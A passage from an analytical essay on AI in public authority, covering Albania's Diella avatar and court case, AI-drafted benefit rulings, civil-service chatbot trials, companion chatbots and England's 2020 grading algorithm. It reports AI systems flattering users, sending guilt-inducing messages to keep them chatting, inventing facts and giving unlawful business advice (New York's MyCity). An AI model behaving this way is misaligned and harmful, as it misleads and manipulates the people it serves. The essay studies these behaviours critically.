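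In May 2026 Kleine Zeitung, an Austrian newspaper, wrote as if a trial had begun, but in November Albeu still described the case as an investigation. Karçanaj, by then the former director, was reporting to the prosecutors under a court order. The accusations are unproven and concern tenders that AKSHI ran, not anything Diella produced.

They are still a useful test of Rama's argument. If the prosecutors are right, rigged criteria helped the favoured companies win. An independent program that drafted neutral criteria might have made this harder, but the people accused of rigging the criteria ran the agency that built the program. No program can protect a bidder from threats made in person. Lutfi Dervishi, a former head of Transparency International in Albania, told Kleine Zeitung that Diella merely hides old corruption behind new software. The tool cannot make the agency honest, but Dervishi's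 claim goes further than the evidence, since an honest agency could use the same tool well.

### The constitutional complaint

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the passages about Diella in the two decrees. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and had ignored the constitution's rules on appointing ministers. Their parliamentary leader, Gazment Bardhi, called Diella propaganda. The party said it objected to delegating public tasks to a mechanism that cannot take responsibility for its choices, not to the technology itself, according to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up in the dock*.

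The court dismissed the complaint on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It held that the passages addressed one person, the prime minister, and laid down no general rules, so it could not review them in the way the members had asked. It also held that the members could not bring a dispute about the division of powers, because they had not shown that anyone had infringed their own powers. The court therefore did not rule on the merits, as 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) explains.

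The court did, however, find that Diella is an AI platform without legal personality that helps to process procurement data, and that the decrees had not appointed it to the Council of Ministers. The rules on who may be a minister therefore did not apply to it, which is partly why the government won the case.

According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the judges also set limits on AI in public administration. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and the official who legally holds the power remains responsible for how they use it. Use of the tool must have a clear and foreseeable legal basis, particularly where it may affect people's rights, and institutions must be able to suspend a system that someone may have manipulated.

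In December 2025, the Albanian civil-society organisations KShH and SCiDEV (2025) found that the government had introduced Diella without a clear legal basis. Albania's AI methodology was only guidance and set no binding rules on oversight or responsibility.

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought that a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image. The majority agreed that Diella could not hold the office, but did not think the decrees had given it to Diella. A third judge supported the dismissal but thought the court should have stopped once it found that the decrees were not general rules.

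On paper, the majority's reading makes a public body responsible if it uses Diella's draft and wrongly excludes a bidder. But the bidder still has to find out that the criteria were unfair and be free to appeal. In the AKSHI case, prosecutors allege that threats stopped companies from appealing.

### The actress

Diella has the face and voice of Anila Bisha, an actress at Albania's National Theatre. She agreed to appear as the assistant on e-Albania, and her contract ran until 31 December 2025, according to NOA's *Aktorja Anila Bisha padit Këshillin e Ministrave dhe AKSHI-n për ‘Diellën’* (2026). She says nobody asked her about playing a minister. She took the appointment in good humour on television soon afterwards, but later described online harassment and unwanted attention in the street. She said that people who dislike the prime minister now hate her too.

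In February 2026 she sued the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, a company called Apel and Rama himself for €1 million in damages. Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that the government called the suit "meaningless" but said it welcomed a chance to settle the matter in court. On 23 February a judge in Tirana refused to suspend the avatar while the case continued. NOA reported that he also rejected the claim for damages, but Ta Nea wrote in March that the main case was going ahead, and Startmag described it as undecided around the start of June. No final judgment had been reported by late 2026.

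The dispute is about consent and personal data, and would be much the same if the state had put her face on a poster. But it also shows how the face helped the government, since a plain database that checks prices is unlikely to have addressed parliament or appeared beside the ministers on the government's website.

### An AI party leader and an AI that drafts laws

The Japanese party Path to Rebirth planned to give an AI a higher title than Albania did, but less authority. Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor, founded the party in 2025 and stepped down as leader after it won no seats in that year's elections to the Tokyo assembly and the upper house. In September the party announced that an AI would replace him, with Koki Okumura, a doctoral student, as its human representative. Agence France-Presse reported that the AI would help distribute resources among members but would not dictate their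 political activities. Party members can ignore their leader or resign, and even an AI that ran the whole party would have no binding authority over the public unless the party won office.

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to use AI to help write new laws and review existing ones. The Financial Times reported that the government planned to link federal and local laws with court judgments and data on public services, so that AI could track the effects of laws and regularly suggest amendments. The government expected lawmaking to become 70 percent faster. Rony Medaglia, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, told the newspaper that the government seemed to want to turn AI into "some sort of co-legislator".

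Legislators everywhere rely on drafts that others write, so an AI draft is still advice as long as somebody examines it. How closely it is examined depends on the country. In a parliament with an opposition, members have a motive to look for mistakes in the government's bill. The UAE has no political parties and its Federal National Council is mainly advisory, so fewer people would have both the motive and the power to stop a bad suggestion. Livermore's worry about friction therefore applies to the state at least as much as to the software. A faster process could also correct a harmful law sooner.

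### Minutes saved in the civil service

Far more officials use chatbots for paperwork than for anything like ruling. In July 2025, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported that uses of generative AI at eleven agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Such inventories count projects, so a tool that tidies up emails counts the same as one that summarises medical records.

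The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and much federal purchasing, combined automation with staff cuts. In early 2025 Thomas Shedd, the new head of its technology arm, told employees that he wanted an "AI-first" strategy, with AI agents that write code and a central store of contracts for AI to analyse. In March, while it was cutting staff, the agency gave about 1,500 employees a chatbot called GSAi. An internal memo obtained by WIRED suggested using it to draft emails, create talking points, summarise text and write code, and told staff not to enter non-public information. In August the GSA launched USAi, which lets other agencies try chatbots from several companies.

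None of the tasks in the memo is a decision about a citizen, but the cuts could change the chatbot's role in practice. An official with half as many colleagues and the same number of files has less time to check a summary and is more likely to act on it without checking. Finding out whether this has happened at the GSA would require an audit, because counts of users or hours saved don't show whether officials check the summaries.

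Britain has measured the savings more carefully. In the largest trial, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, in the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) found that participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about two working weeks a year. But the figure came from their own estimates, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without the tool.

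The Department for Work and Pensions tried to deal with this by comparing Copilot users with similar staff who did not have it. Its evaluation, published in 2026, put the saving at 19 minutes a day. This is probably the better estimate, although it too relied on surveys.

The Department for Business and Trade was the most sceptical. Its 2025 evaluation of a trial with 1,000 licences found that staff saved time on writing and summarising, but found no robust evidence that this made the department more productive. In observed tasks, users made slides faster but at lower quality, and they analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately than colleagues without the tool. Twenty-two percent of survey respondents said they had noticed the assistant making things up. The true share who encountered this may be higher, since some people would not have noticed.

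These trials used the Copilot of late 2024 and early 2025. Current models are much better at analysing data, but it still matters what officials do with the minutes they save. If an official uses them to read a difficult file properly, a tool that only speeds up paperwork may even improve her judgment.

### Summaries that reach the case file

British social workers increasingly use AI tools to record and summarise their conversations with families. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, studied the tools' use in 17 councils and reported in early 2026 that many social workers valued the time they saved. But some had found serious errors, including a summary that wrongly indicated suicidal thoughts. Someone who reads such a summary later, such as a manager deciding whether a child is safe at home, was not at the meeting and cannot know that it is wrong, so the error can change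 the decision even though the tool does not make it.

Summaries of public opinion have a similar effect. The British government's AI incubator built a tool called Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes. The Scottish Government first used it in 2025 on more than 2,000 responses about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, and Consult found nearly the same themes as officials did. This is a good result, and few ministers would read 2,000 responses themselves. But if only one nurse points out a risk, her point may not become a theme, even if it is the most useful one in the consultation.

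Other tools affect the order in which officials look at cases. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that the Department for Work and Pensions was using AI to read the roughly 25,000 letters and messages it receives each day and pick out people in urgent need. Some letters had previously waited for weeks. The system may get help sooner to the people it picks out, but anyone it misses goes to the back of a queue without knowing that a program put them there. They can't refuse the ranking or appeal against it. This is close to delegating a decision, though a limited one, because an official still decides what help each person gets.

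In 2024 Nevada approved a system, built with Google's AI, to help with appeals over unemployment benefits. According to Gizmodo, the software analyses the hearing transcript and the evidence, then drafts a ruling for a human referee to check. State officials said it could cut the time needed to write a ruling from several hours to five minutes in some cases.

Of these uses, Nevada's comes closest to replacing a human decision. A referee who writes her own ruling has to find reasons for it and may discover that they don't hold up, but if she starts with a finished draft, she needs reasons only to disagree with it. In five minutes she can correct the grammar and perhaps a date, but she can't go back through a long transcript. Under the rules the draft is advice, but like the benefits clerk's fraud score, it becomes a delegated decision if referees sign it without judging the case themselves.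 Nevada could check whether this is happening by having referees decide a sample of cases before they see the draft, then comparing the results.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City's chatbot had no part in any decision, but it gave business owners answers that could lead them to break the law. Mayor Eric Adams launched it in October 2023 on MyCity, the city's portal, to answer their questions using Microsoft's AI service. In March 2024 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, tested the chatbot and reported the results in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law*. The chatbot wrongly answered that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that landlords did not have to accept tenants who used housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash.

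Adams kept the chatbot online and said the city would fix the problems, and the site warned users not to treat the answers as legal advice. Such a warning defeats much of the purpose of an official chatbot, because a café owner who asks the city a question expects it to know its own rules.

The employer was free to ignore the chatbot's answer, so the chatbot had no authority over her. But it had the credibility of the city, which does have authority over her. If she followed its advice on tips, the city could enforce the law against her. Until then, her workers would have lost money, even though they had never used the chatbot.

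Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that he would scrap the chatbot. He was looking for budget savings, and he called it "functionally unusable" and cited its cost of about half a million dollars. An elected mayor could end the chatbot more easily than a program that pays benefits, because nobody's income depended on it.

Britain's Government Digital Service tested an advice chatbot on GOV.UK, the government's website, and published the results before offering it widely. In the first pilot, nearly 70 percent of users found the answers useful, but the team reported some invented information and concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for a government site. These findings date from early 2024 and concern models that are now old. Testing before a wide release was more sensible than New York's approach, which was to offer its chatbot to business owners and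 leave journalists to find the errors.

### Do people prefer AI to politicians?

Some advocates of AI in government point to surveys in which people seem ready to replace their politicians. The best-known, *European Tech Insights* (2021) from IE University in Spain, asked 2,769 people in 11 countries whether they would support cutting the number of members in their national parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm. Among Europeans, 51 percent were in favour. Support was 75 percent in China and 66 percent in Spain, but 69 percent of respondents in Britain and 60 percent in the United States were against.

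The question combines two proposals, and the first, to have fewer politicians, is popular in many countries on its own. It also leaves out who would build the algorithm and what it would be designed to achieve. When the same university asked in 2019 about letting AI make important decisions about running the country, only about a quarter of Europeans were in favour. The two surveys covered different countries in different years, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but a person could easily say yes to one question and no to the other.

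Both surveys also came before ChatGPT, so respondents had to imagine the machine they were judging. People's trust may since have fallen or risen with experience, such as watching a chatbot invent a court case or using one to win a benefits appeal. Whatever their views, people may be governed by algorithms more or less than they would like. A Nevadan who would never vote for an algorithm may still get a ruling drafted by one, and Rama's government still runs Albania even for those who would replace the cabinet with Diella.

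## AI companions and private judgment

An AI companion has no binding authority. It does not tax or punish anyone, and its users can delete the app, whereas a Nevadan whose benefits appeal ends in an AI-drafted ruling is subject to that ruling even if they ignore the software. Newspapers have no authority over their readers either, but a description of a democracy would be incomplete without the press. Elected rulers depend on citizens to judge them, so a companion could be part of a system of rule if it changed how enough people judge.

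### De Alencar's argument

De Alencar, a lawyer who specialises in AI, takes her account of power from the philosopher Byung-Chul Han. In *Psychopolitics*, Han argues that power in the digital age mostly works without coercion. People reveal their feelings and try to improve themselves, which feels like freedom but makes them easier to steer. In *The Expulsion of the Other*, he argues that modern societies are losing their tolerance for whatever is strange or challenging.

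De Alencar thinks companions fit both descriptions. Because a companion never contradicts its users, they get sympathy without the effort of dealing with another person, and over time they become less able to cope with people who differ from them. She concludes that this also harms democracy, which needs citizens who can listen and negotiate disagreements.

Suppose a man is quarrelling with his sister over who should look after their mother. Every evening he tells his AI companion about it, and it always agrees with him. De Alencar's psychological premises are that the companion will keep agreeing, that he will come to rely on it, and that he will have less patience for his sister's side of the story. Her political conclusion requires much more. He would have to be just as impatient at, say, a public meeting about a bus lane, and enough other people would have to behave the same way for public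 debate to get worse.

Her May 2025 article offers no data on its psychological or political claims. Researchers have since tested many of the psychological claims but hardly any of the political ones.

### How many people confide in chatbots

A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, found that 72 percent of American teenagers had used an AI companion. More than half used one at least a few times a month, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature by its Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS).

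Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) gives much lower figures because it asked teenagers what they had used chatbots for. In the autumn of 2025, 16 percent said they had used one for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. A girl who once chatted with a pirate on Character.AI for fun might count as a companion user in the first survey but not as someone who seeks support in Pew's.

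Pew Research Center (2026) found that 10 percent of American adults had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4 percent for companionship. Among adults under 30, the figures were 20 and 7 percent (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). JCOTS puts the adult total at 14 percent, apparently by adding 10 and 4, which would double-count people who use chatbots for both.

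*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 adults in Britain, taken before a trial. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4 percent did so daily. Most had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

The most intense use seems to be rarer still. Phang, Lampe and colleagues used automated tools to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025). They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of these cues. This matters for de Alencar's argument because a habit that seriously harms a few people may have little effect on public debate as a whole.

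### Memory, agreement and longer use

AI companions can hold people's attention in several ways, and memory is the most obvious. The software stores details from earlier conversations and gives them to the model along with the user's new message. If a user mentions that he will call his sister on Monday, the app can ask him on Tuesday how the call went. This makes separate conversations feel like one relationship and lets the model fit its answers to his worries.

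But memory may matter less than it seems. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a model that could draw on their previous chats. These participants noticed the difference and saw the model as slightly more like a friend, but memory had no effect on most other outcomes. People who talked to a warm model without memory still tended to feel it was personalised.

Chatbots probably influence users' judgment more by agreeing with them. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it affirms what users think or do even when this is unwarranted. Sycophancy comes partly from the ratings developers use in training. If people rate an answer more highly because it takes their side, the model learns to side with users.

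Many people prefer a chatbot that flatters them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of a chatbot. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Of the participants, 54.6 percent most wanted to keep talking to the version that affirmed their views. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

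Companies can also design their products to keep people using them longer. A chatbot may end each answer with a question, or an app may reward people for logging in every day. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used manipulative messages when people tried to say goodbye. Some messages made users feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted that they would miss something. In an experiment, such messages kept people talking longer.

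In *Are We Still Rational Actors?*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026) see a commercial motive behind these methods, since longer conversations bring in more data and subscriptions. The motive is plausible, but it doesn't show how well the methods work. In another trial that *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes, word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

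### Loneliness and dependence

The best-known trial comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

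People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for how they were at the start. Critics of companions tend to cite this result, but it is a correlation. The researchers did not assign anyone to talk for longer, and some people may have talked more because their month was going badly.

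The random assignments are better evidence of cause. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent on the chatbot than conversations on topics they chose themselves. Voice users were a little less lonely and less dependent than text users, although this advantage faded with heavy use. These comparisons are still imperfect, because the researchers adjusted for how long people talked, which depended partly on the version they were assigned.

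On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and saw slightly less of other people. Nobody in the trial went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

Kirk and colleagues tested the chatbot's personality more directly. They altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm ones joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user. Each of the 2,028 participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

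At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, people grew sadder about their conversations ending, and more so with the warm versions. The researchers compare this to the way an addict can want something more while enjoying it less. About 23 percent of all participants showed a mild form of this pattern. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, roughly one extra person showed it.

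The warm versions had no measurable effect on loneliness, depression or general well-being. People who discussed emotional topics ended with very slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. These findings are causal, but they compare one chatbot with another, so they can't show whether participants would have been better off without one.

There is also evidence of benefit. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which companions temporarily reduced loneliness, especially when people felt heard, and others in which structured mental health programmes reduced anxiety. In the Common Sense Media survey, nearly 40 percent of teenagers who used companions said they had applied social skills they practised with them to real relationships. JCOTS mentions a mental health treatment chatbot that improved symptoms of depression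 and anxiety after two months, but the benefit was negligible by three months.

Longer studies are rarer and harder to interpret. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to still do so at the end. Those heavy users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

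De Alencar would predict this, but the links were weak, and the second survey measured chatbot use and human contact at the same time, so it could not show which changed first. A man may have stopped speaking to his sister before he started talking to a companion. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and they may have differed from those who did. Many users do leave, as 108 of the returning participants had given up Character.AI.

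### Does flattery make people worse citizens?

The study closest to de Alencar's argument is the longest experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters where flattery could do real harm. Many involved a questionable decision, such as ending a friendship.

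By the end, people with the flattering version were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral version. The difference is small, but the researchers think it could add up among hundreds of millions of users. They suggest that people judge their friends against the chatbot, which makes them feel understood with no effort on their part.

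This supports part of de Alencar's psychological account. However, the flattered participants spent no less time with other people. They also showed no loss of intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one might be wrong. This was about the closest the study came to measuring an ability citizens need. In a separate experiment with a single conversation about a conflict, flattery did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

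Other researchers have found more worrying effects. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work by Rathje and others in which sycophantic AI made people's political views more extreme, and work by Cheng and others in which it made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. Both effects followed short exposure, and it is unclear how long they last or how they compare with the effect of talking with friends who share one's politics.

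That comparison matters because people avoided disagreement long before chatbots. The man might otherwise have complained to an old friend who always takes his side, or watched television. If the companion replaces television, public debate loses very little. De Alencar can reply that even a loyal friend sometimes says "you're being unfair to her". This is her best point, but it counts only against sycophantic companions. Ibrahim and colleagues built a companion that challenged people simply by changing its instructions.

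Han's idea of voluntary submission is hard to test. If a contented user can be submitting without knowing it, his contentment is not evidence that he is free, and it is hard to say what would be. A better sign of power is what happens when he tries to leave. Attachment can make leaving hard even when nobody forbids it, and the rising sadness that Kirk and colleagues measured is a rough indication of how hard. JCOTS describes users who grieve when an update changes a companion's personality. Whoever made the change affected these users' lives without giving them a say in it.

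Most participants in these trials would have lost little by leaving their companion, so it was more like a habit than a government. The company has more power over the minority who become deeply attached, and could use it to raise the price, for example. It could use that power for political ends only if the companion could also change their minds.

### Chatbots that argue

Chatbots can change people's minds in experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes.

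The AI was more persuasive than every group the researchers compared it with. It moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. Coaching from the same AI did not significantly improve their results.

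The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could produce. It wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were very bad at noticing when their partner made things up.

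In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. So the AI could affect what people did with their money as well as their survey answers.

The effects faded, however. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

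This is one way persuading people differs from governing them. A tax demand is still binding ten months later, even on someone who has come to think the tax is unjust, but a persuader who has lost the argument has to start again. The participants had also agreed to take part, heard from only one side and stayed because the researchers were paying them. Outside a study, a voter can close the chat after two messages, and she will also hear from opponents, relatives and the news. She still makes the choice herself, as did the voters who asked chatbots about their ballots.

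Persuasion comes closer to rule if one actor can reach most of the population repeatedly and keep rivals out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how often people encounter a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. This gives AI companions an advantage, because people return to them every day without being paid to. The persuaders in the experiments were strangers, but messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective.

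None of these studies tested a trusted companion that gradually argues for a party, so we can only guess how persuasive it would be. The two roles conflict somewhat, because a companion keeps people's attention by agreeing with them, while a persuader changes their minds with long messages full of claims they did not already believe. If the man's companion began to lecture him about pensions every evening, he might well go back to his sister. A subtler companion could stay agreeable and choose which of his existing views to encourage. This would be harder to notice, and it would suit a company or government that wanted to make people angrier or more passive rather than have them adopt a particular opinion.

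Argumentative chatbots also complicate de Alencar's claim that users never meet disagreement. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, so they had listened to the other side. Whether they became better citizens depends partly on whether the AI's claims were true, and on whether they weighed those claims or merely deferred to the number of them. Danaher's fear that people with AI assistants will become passive recipients of the assistants' wisdom applies to those who deferred.

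### Laws on companion chatbots

New York and California both passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, after lawsuits over the suicides of teenagers. Xin and colleagues find that the two laws have the same foundations: companies must disclose that the companion is an AI, respond to signs of a crisis and protect minors. California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It also lets people sue if a violation injures them, whereas New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

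Reminders that a chatbot is an AI help people who have lost track of that, but most have not. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI and on average saw it as more of a tool than a friend, but many still became attached. Xin and colleagues argue that disclosure rules are designed for rational users who need only the facts, while a companion can gradually weaken a user's judgment. They want protection that continues throughout the relationship, including "protective friction", which would slow down the user much as the officials Livermore defends can slow down the state.

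China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the rules approached. A draft from December 2025 would have made providers watch for signs of dependence and remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use.

According to JCOTS, 16 American states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. Most of these laws address emotional harm such as dependence, self-harm and delusions. They do little about the political danger, because a companion that politely promoted a candidate would probably comply with most of them.

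JCOTS also concluded that "AI companion" is not a meaningful category for policy, because people seek companionship from all kinds of chatbots. In a British survey it cites, teenagers' favourite "companion" was ChatGPT. A law covering only products sold as companions would miss most of the behaviour it was meant to address, and one covering every chatbot capable of friendly conversation would include homework helpers. JCOTS would therefore regulate design features, such as tactics that make it hard to end a chat, in any chatbot that has them.

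The category may still be useful for some purposes. JCOTS itself reports a study in which researchers posed as teenagers in a mental health crisis. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for companion products. A regulator with few inspectors would have good reason to begin with companion products, even if the law applied to both.

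In 2026, Virginia's legislature sent two chatbot bills to the commission for study. The House bill covered chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship, while the Senate bill was broad enough that it could include general-purpose chatbots. The Senate bill would also have required companies to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and to reduce the risk. To comply, a company would have to monitor private conversations for signs of attachment, and it would also learn which users would find it hardest to leave.

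## Chatbots in schools

Adults can delete an AI companion, but children have to go to school and use much of what the school gives them. Schools can also punish or exclude pupils and award marks that affect the rest of their education. Software used by a school is therefore more closely tied to real authority than software on a phone, though how closely depends largely on what the school uses it for.

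Suppose a school has a chatbot that helps pupils with algebra, a program that scans their messages for signs of self-harm, and one that marks their exams. The chatbot gives advice, and the scanner gives adults a reason to act. Only the marking program decides anything about a pupil, and its marks count because the school adopts them. The other two still matter to the claim about algocracy, because a scanner's alert can lead to a decision, and years of help from a chatbot might affect how well pupils can question decisions later.

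### Grades for exams nobody sat

The clearest case of an algorithm deciding about pupils, which Pamuk uses as an example, is older than ChatGPT. In 2020, an algorithm designed by the exams regulator, Ofqual, replaced England's cancelled exams. An individual pupil's work could count for very little in the calculation.

Teachers sent in a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades, and their predictions tend to be optimistic. The teachers' grades would have raised the share of A-level entries with the top grade, A*, from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent. For most classes, Ofqual therefore kept the ranking and replaced the grades.

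The model predicted what share of a class would reach each grade or better, using the formula P = c + r(q − p). Here c is the share of the school's recent pupils who reached that grade in the subject, and r(q − p) adjusts it for the ability of the new class. The model used national data to calculate q, the share of pupils with the same earlier exam results as the new class who would normally reach the grade, and p, the same figure for the school's recent pupils. The fraction r reduced the adjustment if some pupils had no earlier results on record.

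Ofqual gives the example of a class of 35. In the previous three years, 6.7 percent of the school's pupils had got an A* in the subject. Earlier exam results predicted an A* for 6.5 percent of the new class, compared with 5.2 percent of the previous pupils, so the new class looked slightly stronger. Only 31 of the 35 had earlier results on record, a share (r) of 0.89. The predicted share of A* grades was 6.7 + 0.89 × 1.3, or about 7.9 percent, roughly three pupils out of 35.

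The three pupils at the top of the teachers' ranking therefore got an A*. The next five got an A, the next nine a B, and so on down to the pupil ranked last, who got a U (ungraded). A final step could change the grades of pupils near a boundary to keep the national totals in line.

The pupil ranked last might have been much better than those who had failed in earlier years, and her teachers might have expected her to pass. Neither fact could raise her grade, because the model used her teachers' ranking but not the grade they had given her. For the same reason, a brilliant pupil ranked first at a school that had never had an A* could miss out on one.

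Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight in small classes because no statistical model can reliably predict results for a handful of people. This was statistically sensible, but it meant that optimistic grades survived mainly in subjects with few pupils. In Latin, the share of entries at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the statistical prediction, compared with 0.4 points in mathematics.

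### Four days in August

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. Of about 718,000 grades, 39.1 percent were lower than the teachers' grades, according to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020), and about 2 percent were higher. Most reductions were by one grade, but 3.5 percent of all grades fell by two or more.

Grades were generous overall, with the share of entries at A or above 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019. When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, its predictions were within one grade for more than 90 percent of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But a single grade can decide whether someone gets a university place. UCAS, the admissions service, said that first-choice universities had turned down about 15,000 applicants on the basis of the calculated grades.

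The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* reviewed what went wrong across the United Kingdom, where all four nations had used statistical models. The regulators' analyses had found that gaps between richer and poorer pupils did not widen. Even if that is true, a model can leave the average gap unchanged while holding a strong pupil at a weak school to her school's record. The review found that officials did little to check individual results beforehand and relied on appeals, which schools had to submit, to catch mistakes.

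On 17 August Ofqual apologised and let pupils keep the higher of their calculated grade and their teachers' grade. The share of A-level entries in England graded A or above then reached a record 38.1 percent, according to Tes' *A-level pass rate surges to record high after U-turn* (2020). The following January, the education secretary promised to put "our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

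Robodebt lasted about four years, although its arithmetic was simpler and its errors were worse. England's grading model was probably withdrawn sooner because the pupils all got their results on the same morning, knew their teachers had expected better, and had parents and schools to complain for them. Robodebt's letters reached people one at a time, and many recipients assumed the department must be right. The government had given England's model binding authority over every pupil it graded, but could also withdraw that authority in an afternoon.

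### Machines that mark and accuse

Texas has used an automated scoring engine, which is not a chatbot, to mark written answers in its state tests since December 2023. People re-mark about a quarter of the answers, including those the engine scores with low confidence. A pupil can also have a person re-mark her test for a $50 fee, which the state waives if the score goes up. The fee makes it harder for families without $50 to spare to appeal.

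Software that detects AI writing has no such formal role, but it can acquire one when people defer to it. ABC News in Australia reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 percent of them involving AI. The university dismissed around a quarter of all referrals. Some students had to prove that they had written their essays, much as Robodebt's recipients had to find old payslips. The university stopped using its detector in March 2025.

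A detector's score is only evidence, and a careful lecturer would compare it with drafts or ask the student to explain her argument. A lecturer who treats a high score as proof shows the automation bias that researchers have looked for in officials. A Bucharest biology teacher quoted in HotNews.ro's *Eram la spital și copilul întreba AI-ul când plecăm acasă* caught a pupil without any software. In a test answer, the pupil had written "cosmosis" instead of "osmosis" and used concepts from two years later in the syllabus.

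### Watching pupils

Many American school districts use software such as Gaggle, which scans what pupils write on school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm and alerts staff. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that Gaggle had flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms over homework.

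Finding one suicidal child in time may justify a few hundred needless conversations, depending on what happens after an alert. A counsellor who asks a pupil about a dark poem loses ten minutes, but the same reporting described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whom police arrested after software flagged a joke she had made online.

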